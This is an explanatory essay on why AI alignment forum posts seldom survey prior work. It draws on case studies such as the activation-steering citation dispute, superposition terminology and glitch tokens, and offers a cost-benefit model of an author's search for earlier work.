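# Why alignment forum posts rarely survey prior work, and what could change that

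## What are the alignment forums, and what is a related-work section?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Alignment researchers worry most about very capable systems, because these could do irreversible damage if they pursued the wrong goals.

Much alignment research appears as posts on two connected websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Academic papers in the field normally have a related-work section, which identifies the closest earlier work and explains how the new work differs, but most posts don't. In late 2022, a researcher who wanted to change this drafted an argument that such sections were "generally absent" from both sites. The researcher set the draft aside, then returned to it in *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026), which takes back part of the argument.

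### Two connected sites

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky became the blog's main writers in November 2006. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky used his essays from the blog to seed LessWrong as a new community site in March 2009. Its stated purpose was to refine "the art of human rationality". According to LessWrong's guide for new users, one of Yudkowsky's ulterior motives was that better reasoning would help people think about AI. Activity declined after about 2013, and a full-time team relaunched the site on new software in late 2017.

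The same team built the Alignment Forum. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site for highly technical discussion from around 2015. A test version opened on July 10, 2018, and the full site followed on October 29, according to the EA Forum. Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that one reason for a separate site was that a semi-private forum would best serve some of alignment researchers' needs. But Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the designers also wanted to make it easier for new people to start doing technical research.

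The AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ also complains that alignment writing was scattered over company blogs, personal sites and LessWrong, and that it was unclear in the places that hosted discussion what a writer could treat as common knowledge. This affects citation because a writer who knows what readers have read can safely leave out many references. The founders hoped for that kind of readership, with 50 to 100 specialists who already knew one another's work.

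The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a codebase, a database and user accounts. Every Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong too, and Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Each site keeps its own karma, the score a post earns from readers' votes.

### From draft to published post

Anyone can open a LessWrong account in under a minute, but a moderator reads each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* lists the standard reasons for rejecting a submission. One is "Not addressing relevant prior discussion", which includes arguing against a position without linking to anyone who holds it. According to the guide for new users, which is gentler, not knowing the earlier discussion isn't a serious problem, but moderators may reject the post and point its author to the material. They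 look for discussion that LessWrong's readers already know, so the rule as written doesn't require a newcomer to have read any academic papers.

After approval, the author's posts go live without a moderator reading them first, but they still go through one automatic check. Since March 2026, under LessWrong's policy on language models, software rejects any post that scores too high on a detector of AI-written text, whether the author is new or established. The detector doesn't check whether the idea is new. Moderators also sort new posts into "frontpage" posts, which every visitor sees by default, and "personal blogposts", which visitors have to look for. According to LessWrong's FAQ, a frontpage post should be relevant to the site's main interests, should not depend on recent news, and should try to explain instead of persuade. An author can meet these criteria without having looked for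 earlier posts.

The Alignment Forum is stricter about who can post. Its 50 to 100 members can post directly, but working professionally on alignment isn't enough to become a member. The site usually offers membership only after several existing members are excited about someone's work. Since August 2021, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, non-members can submit posts to a review queue. They get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the post is rejected. Meanwhile, the post is already up on LessWrong, where the administrators can see how researchers respond to it, and a rejection doesn't affect its publication there.

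Journals and conferences peer-review work before publishing it, while readers on the forums do most of the judging afterwards, through votes and comments. The founders preferred this approach. They wrote in their launch FAQ that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or conference, but that an online forum promised faster and more comprehensive review.

### Conversation, draft or publication?

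How much an author should cite depends on what kind of writing a post is, which forum users have never settled. The Alignment Forum's own rule of thumb treats a post as conversation, so a thought is welcome if you would raise it with a colleague in your lab or at a research workshop. People at a workshop don't list prior work before raising an idea. If a listener knows of an earlier version, they mention it, and little time is lost. On this view, commenters supply the citations, and an author who missed something has broken no rule.

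Others use a post as a draft. The AI Alignment Forum advises newcomers to write up their thoughts on LessWrong to get feedback. *An Alignment Journal* (Riedel and MacKinlay, 2026) describes plans for a peer-reviewed venue, partly for work that needs a more rigorous assessment than a blog post receives but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. If a paper is on its way, the survey of earlier work can reasonably wait for it, but the paper may never come. A reader of *Publish or perish*, a post urging alignment researchers to make their work legible to academics, objected that the extra effort could go to other work, and that some authors may be right to refuse it. The same reader pointed out that many peer-reviewed machine-learning papers come with a blog post. For that sort of post, the related-work section is in the linked paper.

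The most demanding view is that a post is a publication. The FAQ that sets the workshop standard also calls the Alignment Forum a "publication destination" and expresses the hope that it will serve as the field's archive and library. A reader who finds a post five years later can't interrupt its author to ask questions, so whatever that reader needs to know about earlier work has to be in the post, or at least in the comments.

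These views can all be true of one post at different times. An author writes a post as conversation, other people build on it, and it becomes part of the literature even though nobody has gone back to add references. This is why the FAQ's two standards fit together poorly. They allow posts to be as informal as conversation, but also treat them as a lasting collection for later readers. The mismatch matters much more for a post that announces a result than for a question or a passing remark.

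### What a related-work section does

In an imaginary post, the author proposes to catch a language model lying by asking it the same question in several wordings and comparing the answers, and reports a test on three models. The related-work section might be two sentences long, one about an earlier paper that used reworded questions to measure accuracy but not lying, and one about an earlier forum post that suggested the lie test, which nobody had run.

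Those two sentences credit the earlier post's writer with the idea, make clear that only the experiment is new, and give the reader two more things to read. Writing them also takes some searching, since nobody can explain how a post differs from work they have not found.

Some forum authors disliked related-work sections because they felt forced to share credit with academics, according to *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections*, which found this a bit silly because a good section often explains why the existing academic work is bad. Giving credit is also the narrowest function of these sections. Readers need to know about a closely related earlier post even if the author never saw it and so wasn't influenced by it. Academics generally accept this wider duty, which Robin Hanson calls the "situate" norm in *Situate Your Essay*. Under this norm, a paper should cite the closest earlier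 work as well as the sources that shaped it.

In academia, authors demonstrate novelty to reviewers. *Related Work*, a guide to writing the section, tells them to picture a skeptical reviewer who knows that duplicating an idea is easier than contributing a new one, and who will not spend much effort checking which they have done. Forum authors face no such reviewer, but a clear statement of what is new still helps their readers. The 2022 draft argued that posts without citations were often less clear than they could be about their own main claims.

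The same researcher's first reason for promoting related-work sections was that having to write one seemed likely to make people read the literature. The researcher thought many people on LessWrong were doing work that already existed in academia or that would have gained from knowing the literature. By 2026 the researcher had come to doubt that writing the section has this effect on most authors.

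Forum authors cite one another, mostly by hyperlink. LessWrong encourages this, and says in its rejection notice that linking to existing posts is a great way to show familiarity with earlier discussion. But a bare link doesn't explain how the linked page relates to the post. If the imaginary post turned the words "consistency checks" into a link, readers couldn't tell whether the linked page was the source of the idea, a rival to it or general background. They would have to read the page and work that out themselves, which a related-work section saves them from doing.

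When a new LessWrong post links to an older one, the software adds a pingback, which lists the new post at the bottom of the old one so that readers can follow the idea forward. LessWrong introduced the feature as an experiment in 2019 and described it as equivalent to "cited by". *2022 and All Time Posts by Pingback Count* used pingbacks as a rough citation count to rank posts, partly to find overlooked gems for the site's annual review of its best writing. Links that refute a post count the same as links that praise it. More importantly, a pingback appears only if the later author links to the earlier post. If the author of the imaginary post had never heard of the earlier suggestion, neither page would link to the other, and a reader of either would have no reason to suspect the overlap.

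A literature review is broader than a related-work section. It surveys what people have written on a question and doesn't need a new result, while a related-work section picks out the few items closest to one new piece of work and explains how the new work differs from each. A good review makes the section much easier to write, because someone else has already done most of the searching. Alignment researchers wanted such surveys, though less than they wanted new results. Before the Alignment Forum launched, its team asked 34 early users how often they would like to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they see). Clearer summaries of research that people had already discussed averaged 3.7, compared with 4.4 for new theoretical work and 4.2 for new machine-learning work.

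### Two literatures and two measures of a search

A complaint that a post "ignores the literature" means little unless it specifies which literature. "Prior work" can mean earlier forum posts or academic papers, and an author may know one very well and the other hardly at all. Sometimes the academic field matters too. John Wentworth's forum research on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, cited work in physics and statistics. According to *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections*, his research did not cite similar work in machine learning, and academics in turn were not engaging with a lot of great work by independent safety researchers.

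Two standard measures of how well a search worked are recall, the share of all relevant documents that it finds, and precision, the share of the documents it returns that are relevant.

Suppose that 20 documents bear on the imaginary post about lying, 8 of them forum posts and 12 of them papers. The author searches LessWrong and gets 10 results, of which 6 are relevant. Precision is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and recall is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Recall is 75% for forum posts alone (6 out of 8) and zero for papers. A broader search across both literatures might return 90 documents, including 18 of the 20 relevant ones. That would raise recall to 90% but lower precision to 20%, and the author would have 72 irrelevant documents to read.

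The author can work out precision by reading the results. Recall is harder because it depends on the total number of relevant works, 20 in this example, which someone who still needs to search is unlikely to know. The person who stopped after searching LessWrong has a page of mostly relevant posts, so the search looks complete even though they haven't read any of the 12 papers.

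## How often do forum posts miss prior work, and what has it cost?

Nobody seems to have counted how often alignment posts miss earlier work. The evidence consists of a few researchers' impressions and the cases that somebody noticed and complained about. The researchers agree that posts cited little earlier work in 2022 and 2023. The cases are more mixed. Some overlaps did almost no harm, and in the two most prominent disputes the authors had cited more of the older literature than their critics acknowledged.

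### What researchers remember

The researcher who drafted the 2022 argument for related-work sections recalled in 2026 that research posts of the time had very limited ones, if any. For example, an Alignment Forum post by Neel Nanda had none. Nanda is a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its answers. His post was about a small network he had analyzed that did modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

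The other example was John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. It left out machine-learning research on neighbouring topics, including representation learning (the study of how networks come to encode useful features of their data) and the universality hypothesis (the conjecture that different networks end up with similar features).

The omission in Wentworth's work looks more serious than the one in Nanda's post. The universality hypothesis is close to Wentworth's claim about minds in general, so readers needed to know how the two differ. Nanda's post lacked a related-work section, but its result may still have been new, and the researcher named no earlier work that it repeated.

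Two people on opposite sides of a 2023 dispute, described below, both had the impression that forum posts often cover prior work poorly. Alex Turner wrote the prior-work section of his post with an earlier complaint in mind, that LessWrong posts often had unclear prior-work sections or none. One of his critics still thought his post was far more thorough than almost everything else on the site. Their agreement is some evidence that forum authors cite little, but an author who cites little hasn't necessarily repeated earlier work.

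No one can work out how often posts miss prior work from the complaints, either. Readers spot a rediscovery only if they know the older work and read the new post, so they catch more of them in popular posts than in obscure ones. Readers who check a post and find nothing missing rarely leave a comment saying so.

### How someone could count

A count would be feasible. Someone could list every Alignment Forum post from one year, remove announcements, questions and bare links to papers, and draw 200 of the rest at random. Sampling high-karma and low-karma posts separately would show whether the posts people read most do better. Two coders would record how many forum posts and how many papers each post links to, whether it explains how it relates to any of them, and whether it claims to be new.

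Measuring missed work would take longer than measuring citation, because a specialist has to search for the closest work that was public before the post appeared and judge whether it shares the post's question, method or result. The coders would also have to ask the author about any close match, since an author may know the earlier work and not mention it. If 60 of the 200 posts had left out closely related work, the estimated rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 36%.

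The specialist would miss things too, but we could estimate how many by having a second specialist search independently. Suppose that for one post the first finds 12 relevant works, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first finds about 60% of all relevant works. The total would then be about 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20. The true total would probably be higher, because both specialists will tend to find the famous papers and overlook the obscure ones.

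Before anyone blamed the forums for the result, the coders would have to treat a sample of conference papers in the same way.

### Four kinds of cost

People who complain about missed prior work often treat several different harms as one. The author may spend time working out something already known. Readers may be unable to tell what a post adds, even when it adds something. Earlier researchers may lose credit. Readers may also mistake an old idea for a new one, and misjudge how fast the field is moving or whose research deserves support.

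One of these losses can be large when another is small. In the imaginary post about catching a lying model, an author who had never seen the earlier suggestion might have lost only an afternoon coming up with it again, while the person who first suggested it lost all the credit. Some of the author's time may not have been wasted, if the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes is right to defend thinking about a problem before reading about it.

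### The dispute over activation steering

In May 2023, Turner and several colleagues published *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*. A language model turns a prompt into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Turner's team ran the model on the word "Love" and again on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the difference to the model's activations while it processed a different prompt. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model that was already old, then continued a sentence beginning "I hate you" with a declaration of love. The method needed no further training. One reader called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen.

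Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who posts as Dan H, asked in the comments whether such posts could have more thorough related-work sections. He pointed out that empirical papers usually mention ten or more works. He had spent many minutes looking for a discussion of *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a December 2022 paper, and found one sentence in a footnote. The paper also changes a model's behaviour by adding and subtracting lists of numbers, but it changes the weights, the settings that a network acquires in training, whereas Turner's team changed the activations.

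Oliver Habryka, who had announced the Alignment Forum's launch in 2018, replied that he had counted about ten works in the section and its footnotes. He thought this was adequate, and that commenters could add anything missing. Hendrycks had misread the page because a formatting break made the section seem to end after two papers. Turner then said the related-work appendix cited 14 papers. He explained that some references had been in footnotes because an earlier version of the post had the section in its main text, and he wanted readers to reach the results sooner. By the time he replied, he had gathered nearly all of the related work in the appendix.

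The complaint was therefore wrong if taken literally. Hendrycks acknowledged the misreading and narrowed his point. He wrote that the works listed after the break were much older, and that the recent paper he cared about still got only one sentence. If the only difference was that one team edited weights and the other activations, he wanted a proper conceptual comparison or, better, an experiment.

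A defender of the post argued that the difference was large because Schmidt's method requires fine-tuning, which means further training on a lot of data, while Turner's needs only a tiny amount of data and far less computation. Hendrycks asked whether Turner's method also worked less well. At least one participant agreed that a peer reviewer could sensibly request a direct test, for instance on reducing toxic text, but nobody in the thread produced one.

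A second machine-learning researcher agreed with Hendrycks. Turner had added a paragraph on task arithmetic, but the researcher still couldn't tell whether the two methods were basically the same. In a longer comment, the researcher argued that Hendrycks had put too much weight on Schmidt's paper and that the closest precedent was a body of work on activations in image models. The researcher considered all of these methods variations on one idea, whether they edit weights or activations, find a direction by averaging or by training, or work with text or images. Turner's team, in this view, had adapted that idea to a use they cared about, so the researcher objected to the post's description of the technique as "a new way of interacting with LLMs". Turner thanked the researcher and expected the comment to improve both the post and the planned paper.

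The thread ended without agreement on how similar the methods were. The participants also disagreed about whether to judge a post as a draft or a publication. One compared posting on LessWrong to submitting a paper to a journal, where pointing out a missing reference is a normal part of review. By that standard the thread did rather well. Turner rewrote parts of the appendix and added subheadings, and other readers contributed at least five more papers, including some of their own. But most of those papers are scattered through a very long comment section, where few later readers will find them.

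The clearest harm here was that the post's contribution was unclear. Two experienced researchers had read it and couldn't say how it differed from a paper they knew. It's harder to show that readers were wrong about its novelty. The second critic cited the enthusiastic reader as an example, but that reader was mainly excited by the prospect of fine-grained control over a model's internals, which matters whoever thought of it first. By May 25 the same reader had decided that another technique was more impressive. Nobody showed that Turner's team had wasted any time, and little credit was lost, since the disputed paper was in the footnotes when Hendrycks looked for it.

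*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the paper that followed from Turner's team, credits prior work more clearly. In a revised version that includes tests on the later model LLaMA-3, the abstract cites 2022 work by Subramani and colleagues when it introduces the steering vector. It then gives the advantages of the team's own technique, which requires no optimization and works from a single pair of prompts. An abstract like that would have answered much of the complaint, although the thread had argued about a paper other than Subramani's.

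### Superposition and Stephen Casper's critique

A few months before the steering dispute, Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who posts as scasper, published a broader critique of interpretability research in AI safety. He thought the people doing it were isolated from the rest of machine learning and were redoing some of its work under new names.

One of his examples was superposition. A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it makes neurons hard to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explained it using artificial networks small enough to understand completely. If a network has more concepts to store than neurons, it can store the concepts as overlapping patterns, as long as only a few are active at a time. The paper appeared on a research site associated with Anthropic, so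 this example comes from the wider alignment community and not from a forum post.

Elhage's team knew that overlapping codes were a much older idea, and *Toy Models of Superposition* is a nearly ideal example of how to cover related work. It states that "Feature superposition isn't a novel idea" and names earlier interpretability papers, compressed sensing (recovering a signal from few measurements when most of it is zero), and neuroscience research on distributed and population codes. It then explains what the new paper contributes.

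Chris Olah, the paper's last author, returned to the subject eight months later in *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), which borrows an example from a 1989 article by Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make 16 coloured shapes. A network could give each coloured shape its own neuron, which takes 16 neurons, or use one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, which takes 8. It could also give each coloured shape a different combination of active neurons, which takes only 4, because four neurons that are either on or off have 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

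Olah argued that these codes involve two separate strategies, rather than being points on one scale from local to distributed. The 8-neuron code combines meaningful parts, which he called composition, while the 4-neuron code relies on superposition. The two strategies compete for the same limited capacity. He didn't claim the distinction was new, thought it very possible that someone had drawn it before, and asked readers to send him references.

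It would be hard to accuse these authors of withholding credit, but Casper was worried about the effect of their new terms. When one defender argued that restating an old idea in new terms can be productive, Casper agreed, but he thought that in the case of superposition it had produced "generational confusion and insularity". A student who learns the subject under its new name will search for that name, which the older papers don't use.

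*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of mechanistic interpretability by two researchers who study language models, reports that popular tutorials in the field often begin their account of the language model literature in 2021 or 2022. This suggests that new researchers can miss older work even when papers cite it properly. Readers then think the subject is younger than it is, and those who go on to do research lose time.

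Casper's other example concerns the aim of interpretability research as a whole. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared interpretability to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Casper argued that this makes it a problem of program synthesis, program induction or translation between programming languages, all of which already have literatures. He thought researchers who missed this had put a lot of unproductive work into toy problems. If he was right, they lost a lot of time, but the loss is harder to assess than when someone repeats a known result, because nobody can tell what they would have done differently if they had read those literatures.

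A reader of the critique suggested causal scrubbing as another case. Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable. The reader thought that Geiger, Icard and Potts had been pursuing closely related research and that the safety community wasn't engaging with it deeply, but admitted to not having looked closely. The same reader saw similar neglect in work on inferring human values from behaviour. Both suggestions need following up before either can be called a rediscovery.

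### Two communities studying the same models

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people who were trying to do original work overlapped so much because of an accident of history. Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing analyses of the inner workings of language models since about 2016, and had their own workshop from 2018. Mechanistic interpretability began separately in 2020 with networks that classify images, where it was a new approach. When its practitioners switched to language models in 2021, other people were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

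The two groups also published in different places. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in private chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community argued against formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many of the academics didn't know that the forum community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

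Once the newcomers started to publish at conferences, academics complained on social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a simple classifier on a network's activations to find out what information they hold. Tim Davidson described watching the newcomers "rediscover" a piece of geometry. Yoav Artzi was more careful, and wrote that the ability described in one finding was "likely not new".

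Yonatan Belinkov made the most specific of these complaints in 2023, and it was about a paper rather than a forum post. He thought the paper, by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others, was important but had failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines. Hendrycks had made much the same criticism himself when he pressed Turner for a more thorough related-work section.

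Tweets are poor evidence of rediscovery because they seldom show the old result alongside the new one. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history includes a few cases that are easier to check.

One example is activation patching, in which a researcher copies some of the activations from one run of a network into another and watches whether the output changes, to find out which part of the network matters for an answer. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited this technique to a paper of that year by Meng and colleagues. Vig and colleagues, and separately Geiger and colleagues, had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. The two earlier teams lost credit, though nobody lost time or claimed a false discovery. Because many newcomers read the guide, the mistake is likely to spread into their citations.

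Sparse autoencoders are a less clear-cut case of missed prior work. These are small networks that researchers train to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. After a team at Anthropic reported promising results with them in 2023, other groups quickly produced a lot of follow-up work. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that language researchers had long been interested in sparse encodings, and list seven studies, the earliest from 2018. But they don't claim that these studies had already obtained Anthropic's results.

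Overlooking the older field's mistakes may have done more harm. Critics of probing had shown years earlier that a classifier can find information in a network that the network never uses. Language researchers responded by altering the information inside the network to see whether its behaviour changed. In 2024 other researchers were recommending the same kind of check for sparse autoencoders, which anyone who had followed the earlier argument could have used from the start.

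Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral, since they come from the older community and some of the precedents they cite are their own papers. But they also credit the newcomers where they think it is due. One example is induction heads, components that let a language model continue a repeating pattern, so that after "ABABA" it predicts "B". Earlier researchers had described individual components of this type, and the newcomers explained how pairs of them work together, which excited the older community. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit a 2020 forum post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist for the logit lens, a widely used way of reading off a model's provisional prediction halfway through its computation. They cite the post ahead of academic papers from 2022 and 2024.

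Nanda conceded at a 2023 panel that his community's efforts to publish in academic venues had not reached those that specialize in language research. One obstacle was that these venues restricted sharing drafts in advance, though they have since dropped those restrictions.

### Glitch tokens

In the cases so far, forum authors and their colleagues overlooked academic work, but the earlier work on glitch tokens was on the forums and social media.

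Language models read text in chunks called tokens and represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In December 2021 a researcher at Redwood Research examined the embeddings in the smallest version of GPT-2 and found outliers, many of which looked like fragments of web pages. One was "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", apparently from a bridal shop's website. Some of the odd tokens were clustered together. The researcher guessed that these tokens had been common in the text used to build the model's vocabulary but rare in the text used to train it, and that the model had put all the useless ones in the same place. In 2022 the researcher prepared these notes for publication, mostly unedited.

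The tokens also make models give strange outputs. On February 2, 2023, a Twitter user replying to the question *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) chose "SolidGoldMagikarp", credited the user @nabla_theta with finding it, and suggested trying to get GPT-3 to repeat it, which GPT-3 couldn't do. The user had found that one model reliably answered with "distribute" and another with "disperse", and had used such quirks to tell models apart.

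A few days later Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published the LessWrong post that made SolidGoldMagikarp famous. They had also started from odd clusters of embeddings, and they described a collection of tokens that models couldn't repeat and the bizarre things the models produced instead. The collection and the range of behaviour were new, but the Redwood notes already contained the outlying embeddings and a plausible explanation for them, and at least one of the failures was already on Twitter. The Redwood researcher had come close to finding the failures too, but had tried only a few of the tokens on GPT-3 and got coherent web addresses back.

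The dates give Rumbelow and Watkins a good defence. No reasonable search would have found a tweet from the same week, and two groups that find the same oddity within days are better described as simultaneous discoverers. The notes were older, but the relevant passage comes at the end of a long technical discussion of GPT-2's embedding matrix, where someone puzzled by a chatbot's behaviour would be unlikely to look.

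If the post repeated some of the Redwood work, the repetition can't have taken long, and the post's wider contribution was clear. The main loss was credit. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) later developed an automatic way to detect such tokens, and it called SolidGoldMagikarp "infamous". It attributes these tokens to a disconnect between creating a model's vocabulary and training the model, which is essentially what the Redwood researcher had guessed in 2021.

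### Logical induction and betting

Two theories can also share a central idea without sharing their results. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It is clearly related to game-theoretic probability, which Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk set out in a 2001 book.

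Shafer and Vovk base probability on betting. In their theory, an event has probability zero if a gambler with a fixed starting sum has a strategy that never puts them in debt and makes their wealth grow without limit whenever the event happens. Garrabrant's team imagined a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Its price serves as the statement's probability. A trader exploits the market if their possible gains are unlimited while their possible losses stay within some fixed limit. The prices satisfy the team's criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market.

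Both theories therefore test probabilities by whether someone could get rich by betting on them at limited risk. Garrabrant's team made a substantial addition by applying this test to logic, where uncertainty comes from a lack of time to calculate rather than from chance, and by giving an algorithm that produces probabilities that pass it.

The resemblance alone doesn't show that logical induction was a rediscovery, because the team may have known the older theory well. "Logical Induction" is also a long technical paper rather than a typical forum post. The overlap may still obscure what the paper contributed, since a reader who knows only one of the two theories can't easily tell which properties of logical induction follow from the betting argument in general and which depend on the new algorithm. There is no comparable evidence that anyone lost time.

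### Weeks lost at Redwood Research

Only one case comes with an estimate of the time lost, and it was a laboratory project, not a forum post. Redwood Research tried to train a language model never to produce text in which a person gets hurt, even when someone searched hard for prompts that would make it fail. After publishing a first paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the team spent several months on simpler versions of the problem, made less progress than they wanted, and stopped.

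Jacob Steinhardt, who advised the team on this later work, wrote in 2023 that it should have reached that decision after one or two months. He attributed part of the delay to unfamiliarity with the literature. At one point the team was stuck for a few weeks on a standard problem that researchers in the area already knew in different terms.

The project's critics thought the literature should have deterred Redwood from attempting it at all, since hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defences without success. Steinhardt disagreed. He argued that any ambitious project that fails looks doomed in hindsight, and said people had told him that several of his own most successful projects wouldn't work. He thought the team had chosen a good problem but had been slow to recognize that its particular approaches were failing. His impression was that Redwood had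 come to take related literature more seriously as a result.

Steinhardt's account is unusually good evidence, because he was close to the work and had no wish to discredit it. It also suggests why authors' wasted time is the hardest loss to see from outside. This case is public because an adviser chose to mention it. If the team had solved its problem in those few weeks and written it up, readers would have seen only a competent result with a missing citation.

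### Posts since 2025

Most of the disputes above date from 2023, and there is much less evidence about posts written since 2025. The researcher behind the 2022 draft thinks the situation has changed because AI safety has become more mainstream and academic, and gives this as one reason for no longer pushing so hard for related-work sections.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) fits that impression, since people from both sides of the earlier arguments wrote it together. They include Casper, Nanda, Rumbelow of the glitch-token post, several researchers from Anthropic, and academics from Harvard and MIT. People who write a survey of open problems together are unlikely to be unaware of one another's work for long.

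But these are established researchers writing a paper. A newcomer who posts alone has no coauthors to point out an older result, and may well have started after the 2023 arguments were over. Coding 200 posts from 2022 and 200 from 2026 for serious omissions would help settle whether forum authors in general have improved. If about 30% of the 2022 posts had a serious omission, samples of that size would be large enough to distinguish a fall of ten percentage points from chance.

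## Why do authors publish without surveying prior work?

Searching for prior work takes time and often turns up nothing useful. When it does turn something up, much of the benefit goes to readers. An author who is neither lazy nor arrogant can therefore reasonably skip the search, even when doing so leaves the community as a whole worse off.

### A model of the decision

Suppose that a search takes the author c hours and finds useful prior work with probability p. If it succeeds, it saves the author T hours of unnecessary work. It also saves each of the post's N readers t hours, because they no longer have to work out for themselves what is new. Authors who count only their own time should search if

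pT > c

and a community that counts everybody's time should want them to search if

p(T + Nt) > c.

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. A search for prior work takes 3 hours and has a 20% chance of finding something that saves the author 10 hours and each of 200 readers 5 minutes. The author's expected saving is 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours, which is less than the search takes, so the author skips it. But a successful search would also save the readers about 16.7 hours in total, so the expected saving for the whole community is 0.2 × (10 + 16.7), or about 5.3 hours. Since this is more than 3 hours, the community would gain from a search that the author has no selfish reason to make.

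Under these assumptions, a selfish author would search only if the chance of success were above 30%, while the community would benefit from a search above about 11%. Their interests conflict only between those two figures. At a 20% chance of success, a three-hour search isn't worthwhile even for the community if the post has fewer than 60 readers.

The example assumes that the author searches before starting the work. An author who has already written the post can't get the 10 hours back by searching. Readers can still expect to save 3.3 hours, barely more than the search takes. Many authors probably think about related work only when they are writing up, when they have the least to gain from finding it.

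Authors can also do a shorter search. If half an hour of searching had a 10% chance of success, it would save the author an expected hour, so even a selfish author should do it. Someone who doesn't search at all must either think the chance of success is very low or not have thought about it.

Selfishness can't explain every omission either. Redwood's team lost a few weeks to a standard problem, perhaps 100 hours of work per person. Even a three-hour search with a 5% chance of success would have saved them time on average. The team may not have known which terms to search for.

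### What a reviewer changes

A reviewer at a journal or conference can give authors a selfish reason to search. Suppose that a reviewer has a probability q of noticing the missing work and rejecting the paper, and that rejection costs the author L hours of rewriting and resubmitting. The author should now search if

p(T + qL) > c.

If q is 50% and L is 20 hours, a 3-hour search saves the author an expected 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 4 hours, so the author decides to search even without considering readers. At the same L, any q above 25% is enough. This assumes that the reviewer knows the older work or is willing to look for it.

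On the forums, anyone past their first submission usually loses almost nothing by omitting prior work, because the normal penalty is a comment. Alex Turner did more work than most when he answered his critics at length and reorganized an appendix, but his post stayed up throughout.

Economists have studied a similar decision in patent law. Inventors can patent only something new and must tell the patent office about any relevant earlier inventions they know of, but they have no duty to look for them. *Prior Art* (Atal and Bar, 2010) models when inventors would search anyway. In the model, inventors search harder when research is more expensive, when they expect the patent examiner to search harder, and when patent fees are higher, which matches the roles of T, q and L above. Under some conditions, they have no reason to search at all.

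Inventors in that model also preferred to search the way the patent office does. If forum authors behave similarly, they will check LessWrong, where a commenter might point out earlier work they missed, and neglect academic databases. LessWrong's rejection notice would encourage this, because it mentions prior discussion but not papers.

In practice, patent applicants search less than one might expect. Sampat (2010), in *When Do Applicants Search for Prior Art?*, compared the citations that applicants and examiners had added to US patents. Applicants supplied a low share of the citations to earlier patents, and routinely failed to identify even their own. They supplied more for their more important inventions, even within a single firm. The cost-benefit model would predict this, since an important invention puts more at stake.

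Sampat's patent data is the best evidence that incentives matter, but it comes from a setting where lawyers and money are involved. Some applicants conceal earlier work they know about because it could narrow or block their patent. Forum authors have much less reason to hide earlier work, so we can't use Sampat's data to estimate how many of their omissions come from not searching.

### The reasons authors give

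Most of the evidence about forum authors' own reasons comes from *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections*, in which its author recalls what people said around 2022. Some thought the academic literature contained nothing of value, either because their own topics were so unusual or because academics were so unreasonable. In the model's terms, they thought p was close to zero.

Turner described a similar attitude in *How I do research*, written before his work on activation steering. He would stare at a problem and ignore existing thinking as far as possible, partly to avoid anchoring on it. He also expected existing work to be "confused and unhelpful", and thought he could do better by thinking hard. He considered this reasonable only because alignment was a young field. An EA Forum commenter claimed more mildly that very little work on that site or LessWrong would fit easily into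 an existing scientific field.

This pessimism is partly justified. The 2022 draft agrees that the academic literature rarely contains the exact answer an author wants, and that people who dismissed AI safety as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong. But the literature often contains useful ideas. In interpretability, at least, the precedents for activation steering and the older arguments over probing suggest that p isn't close to zero. There are fewer known cases in more theoretical alignment research, where pessimism may be better founded. But authors who expect to find nothing don't search, so they never find out if they were wrong.

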